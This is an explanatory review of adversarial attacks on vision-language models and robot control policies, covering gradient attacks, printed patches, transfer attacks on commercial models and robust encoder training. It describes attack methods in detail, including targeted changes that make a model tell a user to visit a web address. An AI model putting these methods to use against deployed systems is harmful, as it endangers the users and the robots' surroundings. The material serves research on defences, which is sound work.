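# Adversarial robustness of vision-language models and whether it carries over to robot control

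## Vision-language models, robot policies and attacks on images

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone has deliberately altered its inputs to make it fail. Research on it developed around image classifiers, which assign each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Engineers have since built similar image networks into much larger systems. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM adapted to control a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs arm movements.

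Small or local changes to an image can make a VLM answer wrongly, and can make a robot that runs on such a model fail its task. Researchers have built defences, but mostly for still images with one right answer. It is harder to test whether these defences also protect robots, because a robot acts many times in a row and each action changes what its cameras record next.

### From pictures to words

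Most recent VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A projector, usually a very small network, converts those embeddings into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's text as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and generates its answer one token at a time.

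Several robot models are derived from the VLM Prismatic-7B. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), Prismatic-7B has a 600-million-parameter image encoder, a two-layer projector and the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. The encoder runs two networks side by side. SigLIP supplies information about what the image shows, and DINOv2 supplies finer spatial detail.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an example in which the VLM PaliGemma 2 receives a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" and answers with a single token, "stop". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. Because it can output any of these tokens, while a classifier with two categories could only output "stop" or "go", an attacker has many more wrong answers to aim for.

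### From words to movements

A VLA keeps the encoder and the language model and changes what comes out at the end. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, write the whole chain as one formula:

a_t = f_a( f_r( f_v(o_t), ℓ ) )

Here o_t is the camera image at time t, ℓ is the instruction, f_v is the vision encoder, f_r is a reasoning stage that some models skip, and f_a is the action head, which turns the model's internal numbers into a command. For a single arm, the command a_t has seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. A function like this, which maps a robot's observations to its next action, is called a policy. Changes to the image can affect the arm only through the output of f_v, which makes the encoder an attractive place to put a defence.

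Policies differ most in how they produce the action. OpenVLA, introduced in the 2024 paper, generates actions as tokens, the way a language model generates text. Its developers divided the range of each of the seven numbers into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, so a movement is a string of seven tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) turned that model into OpenVLA-OFT, which computes all its numbers in a single pass and outputs a chunk of eight successive actions. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used flow matching for π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. This method starts from random numbers and moves them in ten small steps, each in a direction that the network has learned, until they form a chunk of 50 actions.

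Newer policies mostly vary this recipe. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares seven, several of which generate actions by flow matching or by diffusion, a closely related method. These policies are still built on a VLM, usually from a fairly small set. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-VL, PaliGemma, Prismatic and SmolVLM among the usual choices, most of which have two to four billion parameters.

Engineers train these policies mainly by imitation. They show the model recordings of people steering a robot through a task and adjust its parameters until its actions match the recorded ones. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 such recordings. Engineers differ on whether this training should also change the vision encoder. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), says that engineers typically freeze the encoder or adjust it only lightly, to keep what it learned from web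 images. OpenVLA's developers, by contrast, report that adjusting the encoder was crucial for good performance, perhaps because an encoder trained on web images misses fine spatial detail that a gripper needs. If training adjusts the encoder, one that had been hardened against attacks beforehand would be somewhat different by the time it reached the robot.

### What counts as an attack

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning partly by when they happen. Poisoning corrupts a model during training. Evasion, the kind of attack discussed here, alters the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. Christian Szegedy and colleagues named these altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they found that an imperceptible change to a test image could switch a network's prediction to almost anything.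 An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs, though a person would see nothing that justifies the error. If someone repaints a traffic light green, the result is not an adversarial example, because a model that answers "go" is correct.

Researchers also need a rule for how much an attacker may change, and two are in common use.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that an attack may change any brightness value in an image, as a fraction of the scale from 0 to 255. Each pixel of a colour image has three of these values, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255, which Trinh and colleagues call the canonical one, allows every value in the image to change at once by up to eight steps in either direction, about three per cent of the range.

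The other rule permits an adversarial patch: a visible region, often printable, whose pixels the attacker chooses freely while the rest of the image stays as it was. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, and a classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. They laid a printed sticker beside it, and the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define the patched image as

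v ⊕ δ = (1 − p) ⊙ v + p ⊙ δ

where v is the clean image, δ the patch, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and p is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. Where p is 0 the camera image survives, and where p is 1 the patch replaces it. Xu and colleagues point out that faint noise over a whole image is often impractical against a physical system, since the attacker would need to get at the pixels after the camera has recorded them. A sticker only needs to be in view.

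Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and must either query the target model or prepare the image on another model and then try it on the target. Attacks on robot policies can fall between the two, because developers often build the policies from a VLM that anyone can download. An attacker may therefore have the weights of that VLM without any access to the policy.

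Models that answer questions about still images are usually evaluated on clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, the share on attacked ones. Robust accuracy is specific to the attack and budget used, so a figure for 4/255 does not carry over to 8/255, much less to a patch.

### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why a three per cent shift in the input can be harmful, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

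An image x is a list of n brightness values between 0 and 1. A linear model multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. In this example, a score above zero means "bowl" and a score below zero means "no bowl". The attacker adds a change η to the image, with no entry of η larger than ε in size, and the score becomes w·x + w·η. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by ε times the sum of all the |w|. If the weights have average absolute value m, the score falls by εmn, so the drop grows with n even when ε is fixed.

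A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size OpenVLA takes, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the largest possible shift in the score is 0.031 × 0.01 × 150,528, or roughly 47. An image that scored +10 would then score about −37, and the model would no longer detect the bowl. (The true shift is slightly smaller, because pixels that are already black or white cannot move further.) Even an ε of 2/255 would be enough, since it allows a shift of nearly 12.

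Random noise of the same size does almost nothing to this model. If each value is randomly moved up or down by 8/255, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.12, some 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift. Goodfellow and colleagues note more generally that the expected product of zero-mean noise with any fixed set of weights is zero. The damage comes much more from the coordination of the changes than from their size.

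A patch can cause a similar shift by changing fewer pixels by larger amounts. Suppose a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels, five per cent of the image, and the attacker can move each covered value by half the brightness range on average. The shift is 7,500 values × 0.01 × 0.5 = 37.5, nearly as large as the shift from the faint change to the whole picture. Even in this toy case, a model's resistance to one kind of change doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

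Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%. The budget had to be large because the images had only a few hundred pixels over which to spread the change.

Researchers still disagree about how far the example explains deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. But in the experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), the networks were more non-linear along the directions that attacks use than along random ones. The example's arithmetic is correct and gives a fair intuition for why large images leave so much room for attack, but it is at best an incomplete theory of why deep networks fail.

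### What a robot has to do: LIBERO and the closed loop

A robot's task has no single correct label for each image, so success means completing the task, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Most experiments on attacking VLAs measure success in *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark built to study how robots learn one task after another. It contains 130 household-style tasks for a simulated arm, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Research on VLAs generally uses 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten.

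| Suite | What changes from task to task | Step limit | Success of OpenVLA-OFT, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move, told apart by position | 220 or 280 | 97.6% |
| Object | Which object to pick up and place | 280 | 98.4% |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects in the same places | 300 | 97.9% |
| Long | Longer tasks, often with several parts | 520 | 94.5% |

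The success rates come from Kim and colleagues, and the step limits come from *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026). *ELMO* (2026) uses a different limit on the Spatial suite, 280 steps instead of 220.

An episode is one attempt at one task. The simulator sets out the objects in one of 50 official starting arrangements and keeps the arm still for ten steps so that everything settles. Then the policy takes over. It receives the camera image and an instruction, for example "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it", and returns actions, which the simulator carries out at 20 per second. According to *WorldFailBench* (2026), success in this task means that the bowl is inside the bottom drawer while the drawer is closed. The episode is a failure if this does not happen within 520 steps, or 26 seconds, however close the arm came. When *From Reasoning to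 Action* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on the Long suite, an episode that the model ended by declaring the task done still counted as a failure unless LIBERO's own checker confirmed success.

The task success rate is the share of complete attempts that reach the goal, usually over 500 attempts per suite. Papers on attacks often report the share that fail instead. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), for example, the attack success rate is the share of episodes that fail under attack, including those that would have failed anyway. The original OpenVLA completes 76.5% of LIBERO episodes in Kim and colleagues' comparison, so an attack with no effect would still score 23.5%. Baselines also differ between papers. OpenVLA's average success rate without an attack is 68.75% in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs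 via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026). The safest number to compare is the drop from unattacked to attacked success within a single paper.

Episodes also differ from still-image tests because they run in a closed loop, where each action changes what the camera records next. A small error can grow as the arm drifts into positions that no demonstration covered, but the policy also gets chances to recover. Kim and colleagues saw both on a real two-armed robot. A policy called RDT-1B missed a bowl and went on pouring ingredients into empty space, while π0 missed a green pepper and tried the grasp again. An open-loop test feeds the model recorded images and compares its outputs with the recorded actions. The model's outputs don't affect the next image, so the test is easy to run but cannot show drift or recovery.

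OpenVLA-OFT carries out all eight actions of a chunk before it processes a new image, so the arm moves for 0.4 seconds of simulated time in LIBERO without fresh visual input. Li and colleagues call this interval a blind spot. Over a 280-step episode, the policy uses at most 35 images, each of which determines eight actions, whereas a policy that predicts one action at a time would use 280.

### The transfer argument

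Making only the encoder robust is appealing because images from the web are plentiful, while even the largest robot data sets hold between 100,000 and a million examples, by the count in *OpenVLA*. A laboratory could harden an encoder once, on ordinary images, and many robot builders could reuse it. Robustness might also carry over to the robot policy, since some attacks rely on weaknesses doing so. In the threat model of *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, the attacker prepares a patch using only the parent VLM and then uses it against the robot policy, on the idea that the policy inherits the VLM's weaknesses.

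Spelled out, that hope is an argument with five premises. Call it the transfer argument:

1. Training can make a vision encoder robust, so that its embeddings barely move when someone alters the image within a budget.
2. A VLM built on such an encoder inherits the robustness.
3. The robustness survives when engineers adapt the VLM into a robot policy.
4. It covers the changes that a robot's cameras can actually meet, printed patches included.
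5. Robust single decisions add up to completed tasks.

If all five hold, a robust encoder yields a robust robot. The following sections test each premise.

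## How an image is altered to mislead a vision-language model

The argument that robustness carries over to robot control starts with an encoder whose embeddings barely change when an attacker alters the image within a set limit. Whether an encoder meets that standard depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches for a harmful alteration. Researchers have been improving the search since 2013, and a model that resists an early method may have no defence against a later one.

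### The search for the worst change

In the bowl example, the weights told the attacker which way to move each pixel. In a deep network the gradient gives the same information, but only for small changes around one particular image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation with a constraint:

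maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters and δ the change to the image. The loss L is a number that is small when the model gives the correct answer with confidence and large otherwise. Engineers train a model by adjusting θ to lower the loss, but the attacker keeps θ fixed and chooses δ to raise it.

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a very cheap approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

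x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each brightness value in the image rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the best attack on a linear model, but only an approximation for a deep network, because a gradient computed at x may no longer be accurate at a distance of ε. Even so, in 2014 it made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

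Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a brightness value starts at 100, the budget is 8 levels and each step is 2. If the gradient points upwards at every step, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then brings 110 back to 108. If the gradient reverses after the third step, the value falls again from 106. FGSM takes only one step, so it would move the value straight to 108 and leave it there.

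A search like this can get stuck at an image from which every small step lowers the loss, even though another image within the budget has a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same test image. The runs ended at images far apart from one another but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture was about properly run searches, and many researchers did not run theirs properly.

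### One run on a traffic light

In NVIDIA's example, an attacker alters an image of a red traffic light to mislead PaliGemma 2. The attacker has the model's weights and can change the pixels but not the question. The aim is to lower the score of "stop" minus the score of "go". A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so e raised to this difference gives the odds of "stop" against "go".

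| PGD step | Score of "stop" | Score of "go" | Odds between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.13 | 11.81 | about 4 to 1 for "stop" |
| 8 | 9.06 | 13.25 | about 66 to 1 for "go" |
| 12 | 6.97 | 13.56 | about 730 to 1 for "go" |
| 16 | 5.94 | 13.75 | about 2,500 to 1 for "go" |
| 20 | 5.56 | 13.69 | about 3,400 to 1 for "go" |

The model's answer changed from "stop" to "go" between the fourth and eighth steps, mostly because "stop" fell 7.6 points after step 4, while "go" rose only 1.9. The engineers then ran the same procedure with "eject" as the goal, and the model answered "eject". A system designed for only two possible replies might well have no rule for handling a third.

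### When the answer is a sentence

A caption is harder to handle than a one-word answer, because the model chooses each token in the light of the ones before it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use the loss that engineers normally use to train such models:

L(x, p, y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, p)

The prompt is p, the true caption is y, and the sum runs over the caption's tokens. For a ten-token caption, the loss is about 1 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, and about 23 if an altered image reduces each probability to 0.1.

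An untargeted attack raises this loss, which pushes the model away from the true caption without specifying what it should produce instead. A targeted attack replaces y with a sentence the attacker chooses and lowers the loss, so that this sentence becomes the most likely output. This is harder, but undefended models are still highly vulnerable to it. Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks of 10,000 steps on LLaVA, an open VLM that joins the CLIP vision encoder to a language model, and success rates approached 100%. In an example from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a change of at most 4/255 to a photograph of a busy street made LLaVA tell the user to visit a particular web address.

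Attackers can also ignore the language model and work on the encoder alone. They then look for the δ that maximises

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖²

where φ is the vision encoder and the double bars measure the distance between two embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues use nearly the same expression to train a more robust CLIP. As an attack it needs no caption, no question and no gradient through billions of language-model parameters, and one altered image can spoil the answers to many questions. The attacker gives up control over what the model will output. To win some of it back, the attacker can pull the embedding towards that of a second picture, so that the model describes a photograph of a dog as though it were the second picture, say a kitchen.

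Attacks on the full model have much in common with attacks on the encoder. Malik and colleagues optimised images through the whole of LLaVA and found that the embeddings of the altered and unaltered versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.53, where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. So even when the attack targets the model's text output, much of the damage happens before the image reaches the language model. This supports putting the defence in the encoder, at least against faint changes to a whole still image.

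### Why APGD and AutoAttack became the standard test

A researcher who chooses PGD's settings badly will overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed much of this problem to the fixed step size. Large steps overshoot the images with the highest loss, and very small steps don't get far enough to reach them. In their experiments the loss levelled off after a few steps, so an attack with 1,000 steps was not necessarily stronger than one with 50.

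Auto-PGD (APGD) replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that adjusts during the run. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range at once. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the run, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss. The user chooses only the number of steps.

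The loss itself can also mislead. When a classifier is almost certain of the correct answer, the gradient of the usual loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, yet it can make the classifier seem nearly immune. Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a raw score):

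DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged, so the trick no longer works.

AutoAttack combines APGD on the usual loss, APGD on a version of the new loss, FAB, and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the classification. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, tries up to 5,000 random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model withstands all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommended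 AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

AutoAttack needs a fixed list of classes, which captions and open questions don't have, so Schlarmann and colleagues built a pipeline from APGD for these tasks. They first run 100 steps in half precision, a fast number format that rounds coarsely, and repeat the attack with several of the correct captions or answers. They then set aside the images on which the model has already failed and attack the rest again in single precision, which is more exact. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses a similar two-stage test on LLaVA across six data sets.

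Malik and colleagues attacked undefended LLaVA at 8/255 on the question-answering benchmark VQAv2. A single APGD run against one correct answer reduced its accuracy to 26.3%, and the stronger pipeline's full ensemble reduced it to zero. Part of the gap probably exists because the benchmark accepts more than one human answer, so an attack that stops the model from answering "sofa" may leave it answering "couch", which also counts as correct.

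### Images that mislead models the attacker cannot open

The companies behind the best-known commercial models keep the weights private, but an attacker can prepare the image on an open model, called a surrogate. This can work because an adversarial example that fools one network often fools others, even when they differ in design or training data. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this effect, called transfer, in 2013.

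Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, do this with five open models at once. They start from a source photograph x and a target photograph x_tar, and look for

the δ that minimises Σₘ Dₘ( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_tar) )

where fₘ is the m-th surrogate encoder and Dₘ measures how far apart its two embeddings are. A change that only exploits a quirk of one encoder does little for the sum, so the search favours changes that work on all five. Besides the embedding of the whole picture, the method matches small groups of image squares, which carry more local detail.

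To score the attack, Jia and colleagues had each commercial model describe the altered photograph and the target, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a rating of at least 0.5 as a success. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 pairs of photographs on each of five models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, ranging from 55.7% to 81.2% across models. The budget was 16/255, twice the standard one and large enough for the alterations to be visible in smooth parts of some pictures.

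Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, averaged 77.1% success on ten commercial models at the same budget, using only three versions of CLIP as surrogates. On six of the models, success fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The altered images also cut average accuracy on VQAv2 question answering from 60.7% to 16.1%, although they had been optimized only to match a target scene. Extra reasoning gave no reliable protection. GPT-5.5 followed the altered image in 64% of cases with no reasoning and in 70% with high reasoning effort.

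Nie and colleagues suggest why attacks transfer so well. They gave 1,000 photographs to different encoders and compared how the embeddings were arranged, essentially checking whether photographs close together in one encoder were also close together in another. The late layers of CLIP resembled those of two open VLMs, LLaVA and InternVL, and for some pairs of models the closest match lay before the final layer. Earlier attacks had used only the final layer, so theirs targets several late layers together, and it performed better. This evidence is suggestive, but it is indirect for commercial models, because outsiders can't examine their encoders this way.

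All these attacks compute a new change for every photograph. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for one change that an attacker could add to any photograph to make a model describe a chosen target. Lu and colleagues fitted each change on 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others. The changes succeeded in 61.7% of cases on GPT-4o, 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% on Claude. An older attack that fits its change to particular photographs succeeded in 93.0% of cases on GPT-4o with those photographs, but only 3.3% when Lu and colleagues applied the same change to new ones. They counted a similarity above 0.3 as success, while the other two papers used 0.5, so the percentages are not comparable across the papers.

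### Patches, viewpoints and lighting

To make a patch, the attacker runs the same search but updates only the pixels inside the patch, with no limit on how much each one can change. NVIDIA's engineers did this with a white square in the traffic-light picture. They warn that such a patch would probably fail as a real sticker. The search fits the patch to one position in one picture, so a small shift, a shadow or camera noise can undo the effect.

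The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which means averaging over the conditions the patch might meet:

maximise E_τ[ L(θ, τ(x ⊕ δ), y) ] over δ

As before, x ⊕ δ is the picture with the patch added. The transformation τ is a random shift, rotation or change of brightness, and E_τ is the average over many such transformations. At every step the attacker might generate ten versions of the scene, compute a gradient for each and follow the average. If darkening a pixel helps in one position and hurts in the others, the contributions largely cancel. The resulting pattern works tolerably from most viewpoints, although from any single viewpoint it can do no better than the best patch made for that viewpoint alone. The search also takes about ten times as much computation as one that uses a single version per step. Brown and colleagues made the "toaster" sticker of 2017 this way, averaging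 over photographs, positions and sizes. Patches meant for robots need similar treatment because the camera or the arm keeps moving.

Averaging also helps purely digital attacks. Jia and colleagues compute each step over several copies of the altered image, with exposure between a quarter and four times the original and with shifted colour balance. When they removed this stage, average success on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. A change that still works under poor exposure seems to depend less on the peculiarities of the surrogate models. The full attack still succeeded in 80.3% of cases after JPEG compression.

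### What still-image benchmarks measure

Most evaluations of VLMs and their encoders use one of three tasks. In zero-shot classification, the encoder sorts images into categories without having been trained on that particular list. Researchers embed a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" for each category, and the prediction is the category whose phrase embedding is closest to the image's. In captioning, the usual score is CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with human-written captions of the same image, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. CIDEr scores can exceed 100. In visual question answering, the score is the share of answers that match the accepted ones.

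*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) gives recent figures for undefended CLIP. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B by raising the probability of one chosen wrong answer. The table lists these results alongside those for LLaVA and commercial models.

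| Undefended model | Test | Attack | Unaltered | Attacked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Zero-shot classification, 8 data sets | PGD, 4/255 | 61.4% | 0.0% | *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO captions (CIDEr) | APGD, 4/255 | 121.3 | 12.9 | Malik and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO captions (CIDEr) | APGD ensemble, 8/255 | 121.3 | 1.6 | Malik and colleagues |
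| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAv2 questions | APGD, 4/255 | 75.5% | 28.4% | Malik and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAv2 questions | APGD ensemble, 8/255 | 75.5% | 0% | Malik and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMVP questions | PGD, 4/255 | 72.7% | 10.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar questions | PGD, 4/255 | 56.0% | 18.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Six commercial models | VQAv2 questions | Transfer, 16/255 | 60.7% | 16.1% | Nie and colleagues |

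These figures can't be used to rank models, because they depend on the attack as much as on the model. In 2024 Schlarmann and colleagues ran their full pipeline on undefended LLaVA-1.5 at 4/255 and measured 0.0% accuracy on VQAv2. Malik and colleagues measured 28.4% at the same budget with a single APGD run on a very similar model. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack was zero on ten of fifteen data sets, including ImageNet, and 2.69% on average.

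Chen and colleagues also tested random changes as a control. Random noise did almost nothing in the linear example, but Qwen2.5-VL was more sensitive. Its score on MMStar fell from 56% to 30% under random changes, more than two thirds of the drop that the attack caused. On MMVP, random changes accounted for less than a third of the drop. Each test used only 100 to 150 questions, so these shares are rough. Still, some of the attack's apparent success on MMStar is ordinary sensitivity to noise. The rest is specific to the attack. MMStar's questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the attacked model scored 18.3%, as one would expect when the attacker steers it towards a particular wrong option.

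Very different mistakes can also have similar effects on the scores. In classification, confusing two breeds of dog lowers the score as much as confusing a dog with a lorry. A caption that wrongly puts the bowl to the left of the plate can still share most of its phrases with the human captions and get a respectable CIDEr score.

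## How vision encoders are made robust and how much protection reaches the full model

Undefended CLIP and LLaVA collapse under faint changes to an image. The first two premises of the transfer argument are that an encoder can be trained so that such changes hardly move its embeddings, and that a VLM built on that encoder will then resist them too. Most of the evidence on both premises comes from CLIP inside LLaVA.

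### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training a model on images that an attack has just altered to be as harmful as possible. Mądry and colleagues wrote it in 2017 as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

The inner maximisation is the attacker's task. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the most harmful version of each image that the attack could find. E stands for the average over the training images. In practice, the computer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then adjusts θ once on the altered batch. Because the old alterations lose their effect as θ changes, every batch needs fresh ones. With ten PGD steps, each training step needs ten extra passes through the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

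The linear bowl detector helps to explain both the gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy. Suppose a certain pixel is on average 5 brightness levels lighter in pictures with a bowl than in pictures without one. Ordinary training gives this weak clue a small positive weight, because thousands of weak clues together make a good detector. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can darken the pixel by 4 levels when there is a bowl and lighten it by 4 when there isn't. The pixel is then on average 3 levels darker in the bowl pictures, so its positive weight favours the wrong answer. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, and only pixels that differ by more than 8 levels on average are still worth using. The resulting detector is harder to fool but somewhat worse on unaltered pictures, where the discarded clues would have helped.

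### Two ways to harden CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Repeating that training with attacks added takes a lot of compute, so the first defences briefly trained the finished image encoder adversarially, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. The main choice is what the loss should measure.

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2023, which uses class labels. As in zero-shot classification, each of K categories gets a phrase t_k. For an attacked image z whose correct category is y, the loss is

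L_TeCoA = −log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) )

The loss is small when the attacked image's embedding points towards the right phrase and away from the others. Schlarmann and colleagues identified two weaknesses in this approach. The categories all come from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so the training may distort distinctions that ImageNet's labels don't capture. The cosine also compares only directions, so an embedding can double in length without changing the loss. But a VLM's projector takes the raw embedding, so a change in length may give it inputs unlike any in its training.

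Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text:

L_FARE(φ, x) = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖², with no entry of z − x larger than ε

Here φ_Org is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. The training pulls the embedding of the attacked image back to the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. The unaltered image x is itself one of the permitted values of z, so the maximum can't be smaller than the distance at x:

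‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖² ≤ L_FARE(φ, x)

A small loss thus guarantees that the new encoder treats ordinary images almost as the old one did. The projector and the language model, which were trained on the old encoder's output, still receive nearly the same input, so engineers can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that an image's cosine similarity to any phrase changes by at most 2/‖φ_Org(x)‖ times the distance its embedding moves. If the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. In practice the loss does not reach zero, so the swap makes the VLM somewhat worse on ordinary images.

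The two losses also train the encoder against different kinds of damage. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures with each loss and compared the embeddings. TeCoA's attack cut the similarity between picture and class phrase from 0.285 to 0.120, but the altered picture's similarity to the original was still 0.597. After FARE's attack, similarity to the original was only 0.271, and the picture also matched a detailed caption less well than after TeCoA's. An encoder trained only against label-changing attacks gets little training in protecting the rest of the scene, which a user may well ask a VLM about.

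### What FARE achieved inside LLaVA

In 2024 Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses. They made two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per batch, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP. They trained one version against perturbations of up to 2/255 (FARE²) and another against perturbations of up to 4/255 (FARE⁴), and did the same for TeCoA. Then they swapped each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B, changed nothing else, and attacked the whole model with their APGD pipeline. They scored captions with CIDEr and question answering by accuracy.

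| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions, unaltered | at 2/255 | at 4/255 | VQAv2 questions, unaltered | at 2/255 | at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

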